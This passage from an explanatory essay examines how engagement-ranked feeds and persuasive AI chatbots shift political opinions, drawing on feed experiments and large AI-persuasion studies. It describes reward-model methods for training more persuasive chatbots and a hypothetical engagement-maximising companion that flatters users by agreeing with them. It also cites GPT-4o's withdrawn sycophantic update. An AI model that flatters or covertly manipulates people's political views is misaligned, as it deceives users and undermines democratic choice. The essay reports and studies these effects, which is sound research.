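| Reply | 5 | 1% chance, adds 0.050 | 8% chance, adds 0.400 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% chance, subtracts 0.023 | 0.05% chance, subtracts 0.117 |
| Score | | 0.077 | 0.288 |

The insult scores much higher, although Ruth is ten times less likely to like it and five times more likely to report it. It scores higher because she would probably argue with it, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one.

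The result depends heavily on the weights, which X can and does change. With a reply weight of 0.5, the map would score 0.032 and the insult −0.072, so Ruth would see the map first. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* describes the weights of 2023, when a reply counted as much as 27 reposts or 54 likes. By the blogger's figures, a reply now counts as much as ten likes.

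Suppose Ruth does reply to the cyclist. The system records the reply, and the next day its predictions favour similar posts. After a month of these, she thinks the people who want the street closed despise people like her, and she votes against the closure. Nobody was trying to win her vote, since the cyclist only wanted to complain about drivers and X only wanted to keep her using the app. Harari likewise stressed, in the discussion that the Center for Humane Technology published, that engagement was the only goal the platforms had given their algorithms.

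Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that it is a mistake to infer what people want from what they do. By that argument, Ruth may not have wanted the exchange with the cyclist, even though nobody made her answer. Many users regret the time they spend on platforms that have studied their behaviour in great detail. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about the posts they were shown. The ranked feed showed more emotional posts hostile to the other side than a chronological feed did, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked for them. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead,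 they found less anger and hostility, but this ranking may also have strengthened echo chambers.

### What experiments on feeds found

Ruth's story can be true only if ranking changes what people see and that in turn changes what they think.

The evidence for the first is good. William Brady and colleagues built feeds for Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, and randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to them for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) summarises the results. Compared with a chronological feed, a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other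 party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, as the shared-discussion view would predict. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

The second claim is harder to establish, and the early results went against it. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. People spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Another experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users, cut the content they saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also with no detectable effect on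 attitudes. Experiments that removed reshared posts or political advertisements had similar results. If ranking had been driving Americans apart, we might expect at least one of these changes to have brought them slightly closer.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid X users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. X took no part in the study.

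Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, it raised an index of all the questions on policy and current events by 0.12 SD (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 5.5 percentage points higher than among those who stayed on the chronological feed, and the share with a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, was 7.4 points lower. But among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off changed the index by only 0.02 SD, indistinguishable from no effect. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation.

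The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from news organisations were 58% less likely. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. If they then went back to the chronological feed, they would still see those activists' posts, because it shows posts from the accounts a user follows. Similarly, people who had used Facebook for years before 2020 might still have been following most of the accounts its algorithm had introduced to them.

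This account of the Meta results is plausible but unproven. The switching-on result comes from 1,206 people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves. They were somewhat older and better educated than the others, and might also have differed in ways that no survey recorded. The shift also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving.

A study that varied only one kind of post in the feed avoids some of these problems. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. An LLM checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. It flagged posts with at least four of these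 signs, which made up about a tenth of the average feed. The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. After that, they moved the flagged posts down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in another, each with its own control group. In total, 1,256 people finished the study.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
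|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 | +2.11 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small, but the two experiments moved feelings by similar amounts in opposite directions, which is reassuring. Piccardi and colleagues equate two points with about three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison can make a week of reordering sound more powerful than the evidence shows, because the researchers surveyed people the day after the study ended. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change lasted.

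A much longer study suggests that these effects do not keep growing over time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people for up to six months. Some rankings promoted posts that might appeal to both parties, and one added news from credible sources. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 points and reduced an index of polarisation by 0.03 SD. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if platforms changed the rankings themselves, partly because people would then gain less from posting hostile content.

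Studies have found different effects of a calmer feed on how much people use a platform. The 2024 version of the study by Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent or likes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version that *Science* published in 2025, reports that people with calmer feeds spent slightly less time on the platform and liked fewer posts. In the study by Stray and colleagues, use fell by about 20 seconds a day on Facebook and rose by about the same amount on X. Outrage may therefore be less essential to the business than critics assume. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

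Feeds can thus shift political feelings and priorities by small amounts. The 0.12 SD shift on X is a third of what Velez and colleagues got from one conversation about universal basic income, but the two kinds of influence are quite different. Participants in the conversation were paid to listen to a case for one policy, while the feed moved views on several subjects at once without anyone having to argue with the user.

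### The same voter and a persuading agent

Now suppose the campaign for closing the street runs an AI agent instructed to win Ruth's vote. It texts her, identifies itself as the campaign's AI and asks what she thinks. She writes that her mother can't walk far and that the plan would keep her away from the pharmacy. The agent replies that cars with a disabled badge will still have access until noon. Ruth says her mother's appointments are in the afternoon. The agent looks up the plan, finds a parking bay 60 metres from the pharmacy's back door, and sends her the location. Its notes now mention her mother, the pharmacy and the afternoon appointments. Two weeks later, when the council adds a second bay, the agent writes to her again.

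| | Attention-driven feed | Persuading agent |
|---|---|---|
| What does it optimise? | Predicted replies, likes and other engagement | Ruth's opinion or vote |
| Who writes the message? | Other users, organisations and advertisers | The agent |
| Does it answer objections? | No, it can only show her another post | Yes, within seconds |
| What does it remember? | What she clicked on, watched and replied to | What she said and the reasons she gave, if the operator keeps notes |
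| Can others see and rebut the message? | Usually, since posts are public | Usually not, since the conversation is private |
| What does it cost per person? | Almost nothing for one more post | Little for the arguments, more for getting her to reply |

The agent's advantage over the feed is largest in answering objections. Nobody on X has written a post about reaching this pharmacy in the afternoon with a mother who can't walk far, so the feed can't show Ruth one, however it ranks posts. The feed records that she replies to posts about cycling, but not why she opposes the closure, and its formula doesn't take such reasons into account.

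The feed also has an advantage, because it can measure its success. When the system predicts that Ruth will reply to a post, it records within minutes whether she did, and it can correct its predictions using the actions of millions of people. A campaign using a conversational agent never sees her ballot. It has only her word for what she thinks, and she may say she is convinced just to end the conversation. An agent trained on such answers may become good at getting people to say they agree without changing how they vote. Survey experiments partly solve this problem by asking people for their opinions separately from the conversation, but a campaign can't do that with every voter it texts.

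Privacy matters most when a message is wrong or inconsistent. If the cyclist's post claims that the closure will ban ambulances, a paramedic can correct it in a reply. If the agent promises Ruth a parking bay by the back door and promises a shopkeeper that the back street will have no parking, neither can see the contradiction. Feeds are less public than they look, because Ruth and the shopkeeper see different posts, but a journalist can still look up each post, unlike Ruth's text messages.

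The costs are closer than they might appear from the table, because the agent's operator still has to pay to reach voters. The feed already has Ruth's attention, since she opens the app several times a day unprompted.

### Mixed cases

An operator can design either a feed or a conversational agent to hold attention or to win votes, though the comparison so far has been between a feed designed to hold attention and an agent designed to win votes.

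A platform's owner could make a feed persuade by raising the scores of posts that favour one side. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from the ordinary pursuit of engagement. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, but they also cite an earlier study that found a tilt towards right-wing content on Twitter well before the purchase. So a tilt alone doesn't show that anyone intended it. The two cases can't be separated by their underlying technology either, since X adapted its ranking model from Grok-1, an LLM released by xAI.

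A company can also build a chatbot to hold attention. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, depend on people coming back. Harari contrasts intimacy with attention in his essay, but a company may want intimacy mainly because it holds attention so well. Suppose Ruth uses such an app, and its developer has trained the chatbot to maximise the time she spends on it. One evening she complains about the cyclist. If the chatbot tells her that most supporters of the closure are pleasant, she may feel criticised and put the phone down. If it agrees that cyclists are insufferable, she may talk for another half an hour.

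So such a companion would tend to confirm whatever opinion its user already held. It could harden Ruth's opposition to the closure and a cyclist's support for it. This makes it much more like the feed than like the campaign's agent, even though it writes its own messages and answers what she says, and its political effect would again be a by-product.

Something similar happened by accident in an ordinary chatbot, GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew an update to it in April 2025 because the updated version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ratings and time spent are different measures, but both reward a chatbot for pleasing its user.

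Advertising gives a chatbot company more reason to want people to keep talking, even if the advertisements never influence any individual answer. A company that charges a flat monthly fee loses a little money on every extra message, because each reply uses computing power. Once it sells advertisements, each extra message is another chance to show one, so a longer conversation can become more profitable than a short one. OpenAI, which began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, says that they do not influence its answers.

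Holding a user's attention and persuading them conflict at some point, because a persuader eventually has to tell the user something they don't want to hear, while a system designed only to hold attention never does. An operator could pursue both goals in sequence by having an agent provide months of pleasant conversation and then say a few words about a vote. Experiments on rapport could test whether the earlier conversations would make those words more persuasive. The operator would also need the agent to raise the subject, since people seldom bring up politics with chatbots themselves.

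The campaign's agent also needs attention, since Ruth might never have answered its text. If the campaign ran the agent as an account on X instead, its posts would go through the same ranking as the cyclist's, and the operator would adapt to that ranking. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, so an operator with ten posts would do better to spread them over ten accounts. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 for original posts. An account that spent the spring chatting with Ruth about gardening until she followed it back would therefore have a better chance of reaching her in the autumn. X presumably designed both rules to make feeds more varied and sociable, but they also give an advantage to an operator who patiently builds relationships through many accounts.

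Ranking also limits what such an operator can gain. Ruth is most likely to see posts that provoke her into replying, so an agent that called her lazy would reach her easily but lose her vote. A social media campaign therefore has to balance reach against persuasion, while a chatbot that Ruth opens herself does not.

The difference in goals depends on the operator and can change with a new business model. The difference in who writes the messages is shrinking as AI accounts supply more of what feeds show. Privacy separates a chatbot from a feed, but an account like Dana argues in public threads where others can join in. The most consistent difference is the ability to answer objections. Companions, chatbots with advertising and campaign agents can all respond to what Ruth says about her mother, and a feed can't, however its owner sets the weights. How much this ability matters to politics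 depends on how far such answers move people's opinions.

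## How far a conversation with AI moves political views

In paid studies, one conversation with a persuasive chatbot moves people's views on a policy by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. It moves Americans' preference between two famous presidential candidates by much less. In both cases, most of the shift seems to fade within about a month.

### Candidates and a ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots in three national elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0, for Kamala Harris, to 100, for Donald Trump. Each then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, and answered the same question again. The researchers repeated the design in Canada and Poland in 2025. Participants knew that the AI would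 try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

These election experiments had no control group. Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked with opposing chatbots, so each gap in the table combines the effects of both chatbots. In Canada and Poland, they also told some chatbots to argue without facts or evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference, 0 to 100 | Gap without facts | Gap in share intending to vote for each candidate |
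|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7) | Not tested | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 | Mark Carney 8.4, Pierre Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 | Rafał Trzaskowski 9.5, Karol Nawrocki 6.3 |

Voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved furthest. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Polskie Radio puts this at roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from an advertisement.

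Rand also said, in an interview in The Star's *Studies* (2025), that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their vote. That figure is similar to the gaps in the last column, which compare two opposing chatbots, so a campaign whose rival had no chatbot would gain less than the full gap. In Canada, the share intending to vote for Carney rose by 5.0 points among people who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot. If both parties had equally good chatbots and reached the same voters, the effects might largely cancel out.

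Familiarity with the candidates may explain why Americans moved so little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters responded more to information about candidates they knew less about, and by 2024 few Americans had much left to learn about Trump. The American chatbots moved people further when discussing policy than when discussing the candidates' personalities.

The result for a Massachusetts ballot measure fits the same explanation. The measure proposed legalising some psychedelic drugs, a subject on which many voters had probably heard few arguments. Among 193 people without strong views, those who talked with a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with one arguing against it (95% interval 17.0 to 28.5). Half of that gap is about 11 points, close to the effect of one chatbot on a typical policy.

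People with strong views also changed their opinions. Compared with a control group, 99 strong opponents became 14.8 points more supportive and 209 strong supporters became 5.6 points less supportive. The effect carried over only partly to related questions. Among people without strong views, opinions differed between users of the two chatbots by 8.9 points on legalising drugs in general and by 5.3 points on legalising synthetic drugs. The difference on legalising cannabis was only 2.6 points and was not statistically significant.

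### Policies, and what conversation adds to a written message

The largest body of evidence concerns policies. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with 19 models, published in *Science* in December 2025, involved 42,357 people, who had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. The often-cited figure of 76,977 participants counts many of these people more than once, because they took part in more than one of the three studies.

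On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. Participants in those conversations had actually moved by 15.9 points on average, or 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed.

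The participants were volunteers from an online panel and were not representative of the British population. Weighting the results by age, sex and education made almost no difference. But weighting can't correct for people's willingness to join such a study, which is part of Simon and Tadepalli's objection.

Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message by the same LLM, without a conversation:

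| Model | Effect of the message | Additional effect of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 2.9 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 3.6 points |

So a short text that answers no objections had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. This matters when comparing chatbots with feeds, because an account on X can post 200 words as easily as a chatbot can send them.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Its studies were smaller and might have missed a difference of three points. The larger study is more convincing on whether conversation helps, but it doesn't show why. Its conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, and gave people more material as well as answers to their objections. A fairer test would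 compare the conversation with an article of the same length that made as many claims. If the article did equally well, answering objections would matter less than it seems to.

### Larger models and post-training

Researchers often measure the size of a model by the computing power that went into its first training on text. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models, whose developers let anyone download and modify them, identical training for conversation. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Among commercial models, which companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no detectable effect. Pooling all the models gives a rough formula:

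extra persuasion = 1.59 × log₁₀(how many times more computing power)

By this formula, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the best models of early 2025 would gain about 3.2 points. By comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though Hackenburg and colleagues believe that the two differed only in post-training. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI presumably did not design the update to make GPT-4o more persuasive about British politics, so chatbots may become more persuasive as a by-product of other changes.

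Hackenburg and colleagues also trained for persuasion on purpose. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's possible replies:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained the reward model to predict, from a conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies.
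4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score.

Using a reward model to choose among drafts added 2.3 points to the average effect of two open models, which was 7.3 points without it. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only 0.6 points to the effect of the commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

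The small model's improvement is probably the most worrying of these results. The model can run on a laptop, so a company's safeguards on its own chatbot would not restrain someone who used it. The main obstacle to training such a model would be getting tens of thousands of conversations with records of the participants' opinions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded much of this research, does not let researchers share most transcripts from a later study, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

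A model's instructions also affect how persuasive it is. Telling it to supply facts and evidence moved views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

Differences between models do not show up in every study. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between chatbots built on GPT, DeepSeek and Llama. The newer models in the 2026 contest with human experts moved opinion by about 14 points, but much of the increase over earlier models could be due to how the contest was run. Conversations were longer, every model had instructions to supply information, and expert debaters had picked the positions they thought easiest to defend.

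### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people discussed one of ten British policies by text with either an AI or a human, without learning which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary panel members to world champion debaters. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to all but the random laypeople, and paid some groups for each conversation based on how they compared with the AI.

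| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days with the issues | 6.9 |
| Laypeople selected by a tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid research in all | 9.7 |
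| AI | 6 models | An instruction to supply information | 13.9 |

Even the most persuasive individual human, a coached debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, did not match the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups. Some would have switched without any persuasion, but the difference between AI and humans is still large.

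Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 debaters a coaching tool. It let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. It also showed what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their effect on the other person's views rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

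Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. Before coaching, the debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

This tie changes what the headline result means. Reply for reply, the AI argued about as well as a coached champion debater. It won because it could say far more in the same conversation. A campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down, so the advantage matters in practice, though it might shrink where voters won't read 300 words at a time, such as in text messages.

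The contest also favored the AI in some ways. The humans could not paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply, although a real campaign would let its staff do both. The debaters' pace works out to about 34 words a minute, and people talk several times faster. Canvassers who have had thousands of conversations with the public may also rely on skills they can't use in a text chat. So the results are clear for text conversations between strangers, but not for conversations on the doorstep or between friends.

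### Why extra claims might persuade

The usual explanation for AI's lead is its higher claim density. The broadest evidence for this comes from the 19-model experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. Those that produced more claims also persuaded more (r = 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all the conditions they varied, claim density could explain 44% of the differences in persuasive effect, and 75% among the commercial models.

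Correlations of this kind don't establish that the claims cause the persuasion. The researchers can be confident that the instructions caused the differences in persuasion, because they assigned those randomly, but they did not randomly assign the number of claims. An instruction to supply evidence may also make a chatbot write more, sound more certain or stick to the subject, and any of these might be the real cause.

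Suppose a chatbot is arguing for a sugar tax. When told to use evidence, it cites eight studies in a calm, organised reply. When told to tell a story, it describes a boy with diabetes and mentions one study. If the first reply changes readers' views more, the cause may be the seven extra studies or the calm organisation. Comparing more sets of instructions can't separate the two if evidence and organisation always occur together.

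Another problem with individual conversations is that people who are open to persuasion may ask more questions, and so draw more claims out of the chatbot. Their openness would then cause both the extra claims and the change of opinion.

Two other experiments come closer to testing this explanation. Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts, which shrank the gap between opposing chatbots by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI's length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its effect fell by 4.2 points. In line with the explanation, people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6 or 7.

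Both tests still change several things at once. A chatbot without facts may seem evasive, and one that takes 92 seconds to reply may lose people's interest. In the contest with humans, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, which is some evidence that length alone doesn't explain the effect.

The human results allow a rough check. The figures on coaching imply that debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to 4.6, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. That is three doublings between the coached debaters and the AI, which were 4.2 points apart:

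(13.9 − 9.7) ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 4.6) ≈ 1.4 points per doubling

At that rate, increasing claims by 54% should add 0.9 points, close to the 1.0 that coaching seems to have added. So the claim-density explanation predicts the failure of coaching. The debaters learned to copy the AI's method but could not type fast enough to benefit much from it.

The slowed AI fits this pattern less well. It made 12 claims to the coached debaters' 4.6, so it should have beaten them by about 1.9 points, but it only tied. This crude calculation from a few averages suggests that the debaters persuaded more per claim. In a more careful analysis that included the slowed AI, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

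The calculation also shows diminishing returns from adding claims. If each claim added 0.3 points, the AI's 32 extra claims would have put it nearly 10 points ahead of the coached debaters, more than twice its actual lead. A campaign would gain much more by going from 5 claims to 10 than from 35 to 40.

Even if claims do cause persuasion, it isn't clear how. Each claim might strengthen the case a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or the number of claims might itself impress people. Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. An experiment could test the last one by adding claims that are true but barely relevant. If those also persuaded people, the length of the list would explain much of the effect.

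### What remains months later

| Study | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | More than a month | 34% of the immediate change by one method, 26% by another |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against humans | 5 to 10 months | AI: 1.9 points of 12.9. Humans: 0.4 of 7.3 |

The American figures depend heavily on the method. Lin and colleagues got 34% by checking whether the people who moved most during the study were still furthest from their starting point at the follow-up. But some of them might have moved without the chatbot. For example, someone who spends eight minutes typing her thoughts on Harris may settle on a firmer view and still hold it a month later. Lin and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because they took the first two measurements only minutes apart.

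The direct method compares people who talked with opposing chatbots, so it keeps the benefit of random assignment. It gave a similar estimate of 26%, but the difference in candidate preference was no longer statistically significant. The share intending to vote for Harris was still 3.0 points higher among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot (95% interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the share intending to vote for Trump showed no lasting difference. Some of the effect probably survived, though the study was too small to measure how much.

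The longest follow-up supports a small lasting effect on views about policies. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from the contest between AI and human persuaders, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies responded. The AI's effect had fallen by about 85% but was still detectable (1.9 points, 95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

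If 40% of the remaining effect lasted each month, only 1% would be left after five months, but about 15% was left after a typical gap of ten months. The 40% and 15% figures come from different studies, but together they suggest that most of the shift disappears quickly and a small part lasts. Perhaps people forget most of what the chatbot told them and remember one argument.

The part of the effect that lasts is also evidence that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for months. But it is small enough that timing would matter a great deal to a campaign. A conversation the night before an election could have several times the effect of the same conversation in the spring. An operator who could talk to people every week might not need the effects to last. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations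 add up or only restore what people have forgotten.

### From opinions to actions

A campaign gains little from moving survey answers by 10 points if nobody then acts. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom, a chatbot tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

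In the first experiment, people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something else. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely. They were also more willing to give to the organisation, donating an extra 4.9% of a bonus payment in the first experiment, about £0.08 on average.

These actions took little effort, and the petition appeared straight after the conversation. Voting takes more effort and may happen days later, so the effect may not carry over to it. But the signatures show that chatbots can change what people do as well as how they answer surveys.

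Conversations that changed more opinions did not reliably produce more signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). Across eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

These correlations don't rule out a moderate link between changing opinions and prompting action. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which leaves little variation for changes in opinion to predict.

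The result for information is firmer. Telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions in both experiments. In the first, it was no better than other instructions at getting signatures. In the second, it came last of the eight:

| Strategy | Effect on signing |
|---|---|
| All the strategies, with the chatbot free to choose | 23.7 percentage points |
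| Helping the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Supplying facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Similarly, strategies that people said taught them more changed opinions more (r = 0.85) but did not get more signatures (r = −0.16). Claim density may therefore explain why AI changes minds but not why it gets people to act.

The two effects seem to occur in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. This makes sense, because supporters can't become much more favourable but may not have signed yet. A fact about pig farming could persuade someone who had never thought about it, while someone who already opposes the farms mainly needs a link and a reason to click on it now.

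Lin and colleagues found something similar in the United States. Their chatbots mainly changed the preferences of people who opposed the candidate the chatbot promoted. Among that candidate's supporters, they raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points compared with supporters who talked with the other side's chatbot. Most participants had already said they were certain to vote. Among those who hadn't, the difference was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. Results in Canada and Poland were mixed, and nobody checked whether participants voted.

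AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the fourth experiment of the contest with human persuaders, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed against Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM made by Anthropic, to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 7 pence per person and the AI an extra 21 pence.

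The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, such as what a given sum would pay for. This is also information, but about the effect of the action rather than about the issue. The difference may matter, because in the petition experiments general facts about a cause were the least effective way to get people to act on it. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 and detected no effect of the earlier conversation, whether with the AI or a canvasser, on how much they gave.

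## Whether rapport makes AI more persuasive

Harari worries that people will take political advice from chatbots they have come to care about. Suppose Ruth has talked with a companion app most evenings since the spring. In the week of the vote, the companion tells her that the street ought to close to cars, gives three reasons, and she changes her mind. Her fondness for it might explain this, but so might several other things:

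| Possible explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Ruth likes the companion | A warmer chatbot persuades more with the same arguments |
| She trusts its competence | Signs of expertise help, and warmth alone doesn't |
| She feels understood | The same arguments work better after the chatbot has listened to her |
| She has told it a lot about herself | A new chatbot with the companion's notes persuades her just as well |
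| She keeps talking to it | Its advantage disappears when another chatbot makes as many claims |

Only liking and feeling understood amount to intimacy in Harari's sense. People trust a tax adviser's competence without liking her, and an operator could copy Ruth's notes to another program. The last explanation belongs to the information view, since rapport would only give the AI more time to make claims.

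### Persuasion between people

Deep canvassing is the best-known case of a friendly conversation changing political opinions. Canvassers ask voters open questions, listen without judging, exchange personal stories and encourage voters to see the issue from someone else's side. In South Florida in 2015, canvassers, some of them transgender, talked with voters about transgender people for about ten minutes. A comparison group with similar initial levels of prejudice talked about recycling instead (Retraction Watch, *Science advances incrementally*, 2016).

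*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) found that face-to-face canvassing conversations markedly reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In *Brief, face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, Akpan (2016) reports that one in ten voters shifted. Chipman (2016), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that support for nondiscrimination laws also rose. The reduction in prejudice lasted a long time compared with a chatbot's effect, most of which fades within a month.

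Deep canvassing combines listening, stories and perspective-taking, so its success doesn't show which of them matters. *Listen for a change?* (2025) separated two of these in an experiment. Trained canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, nonjudgmental listening.

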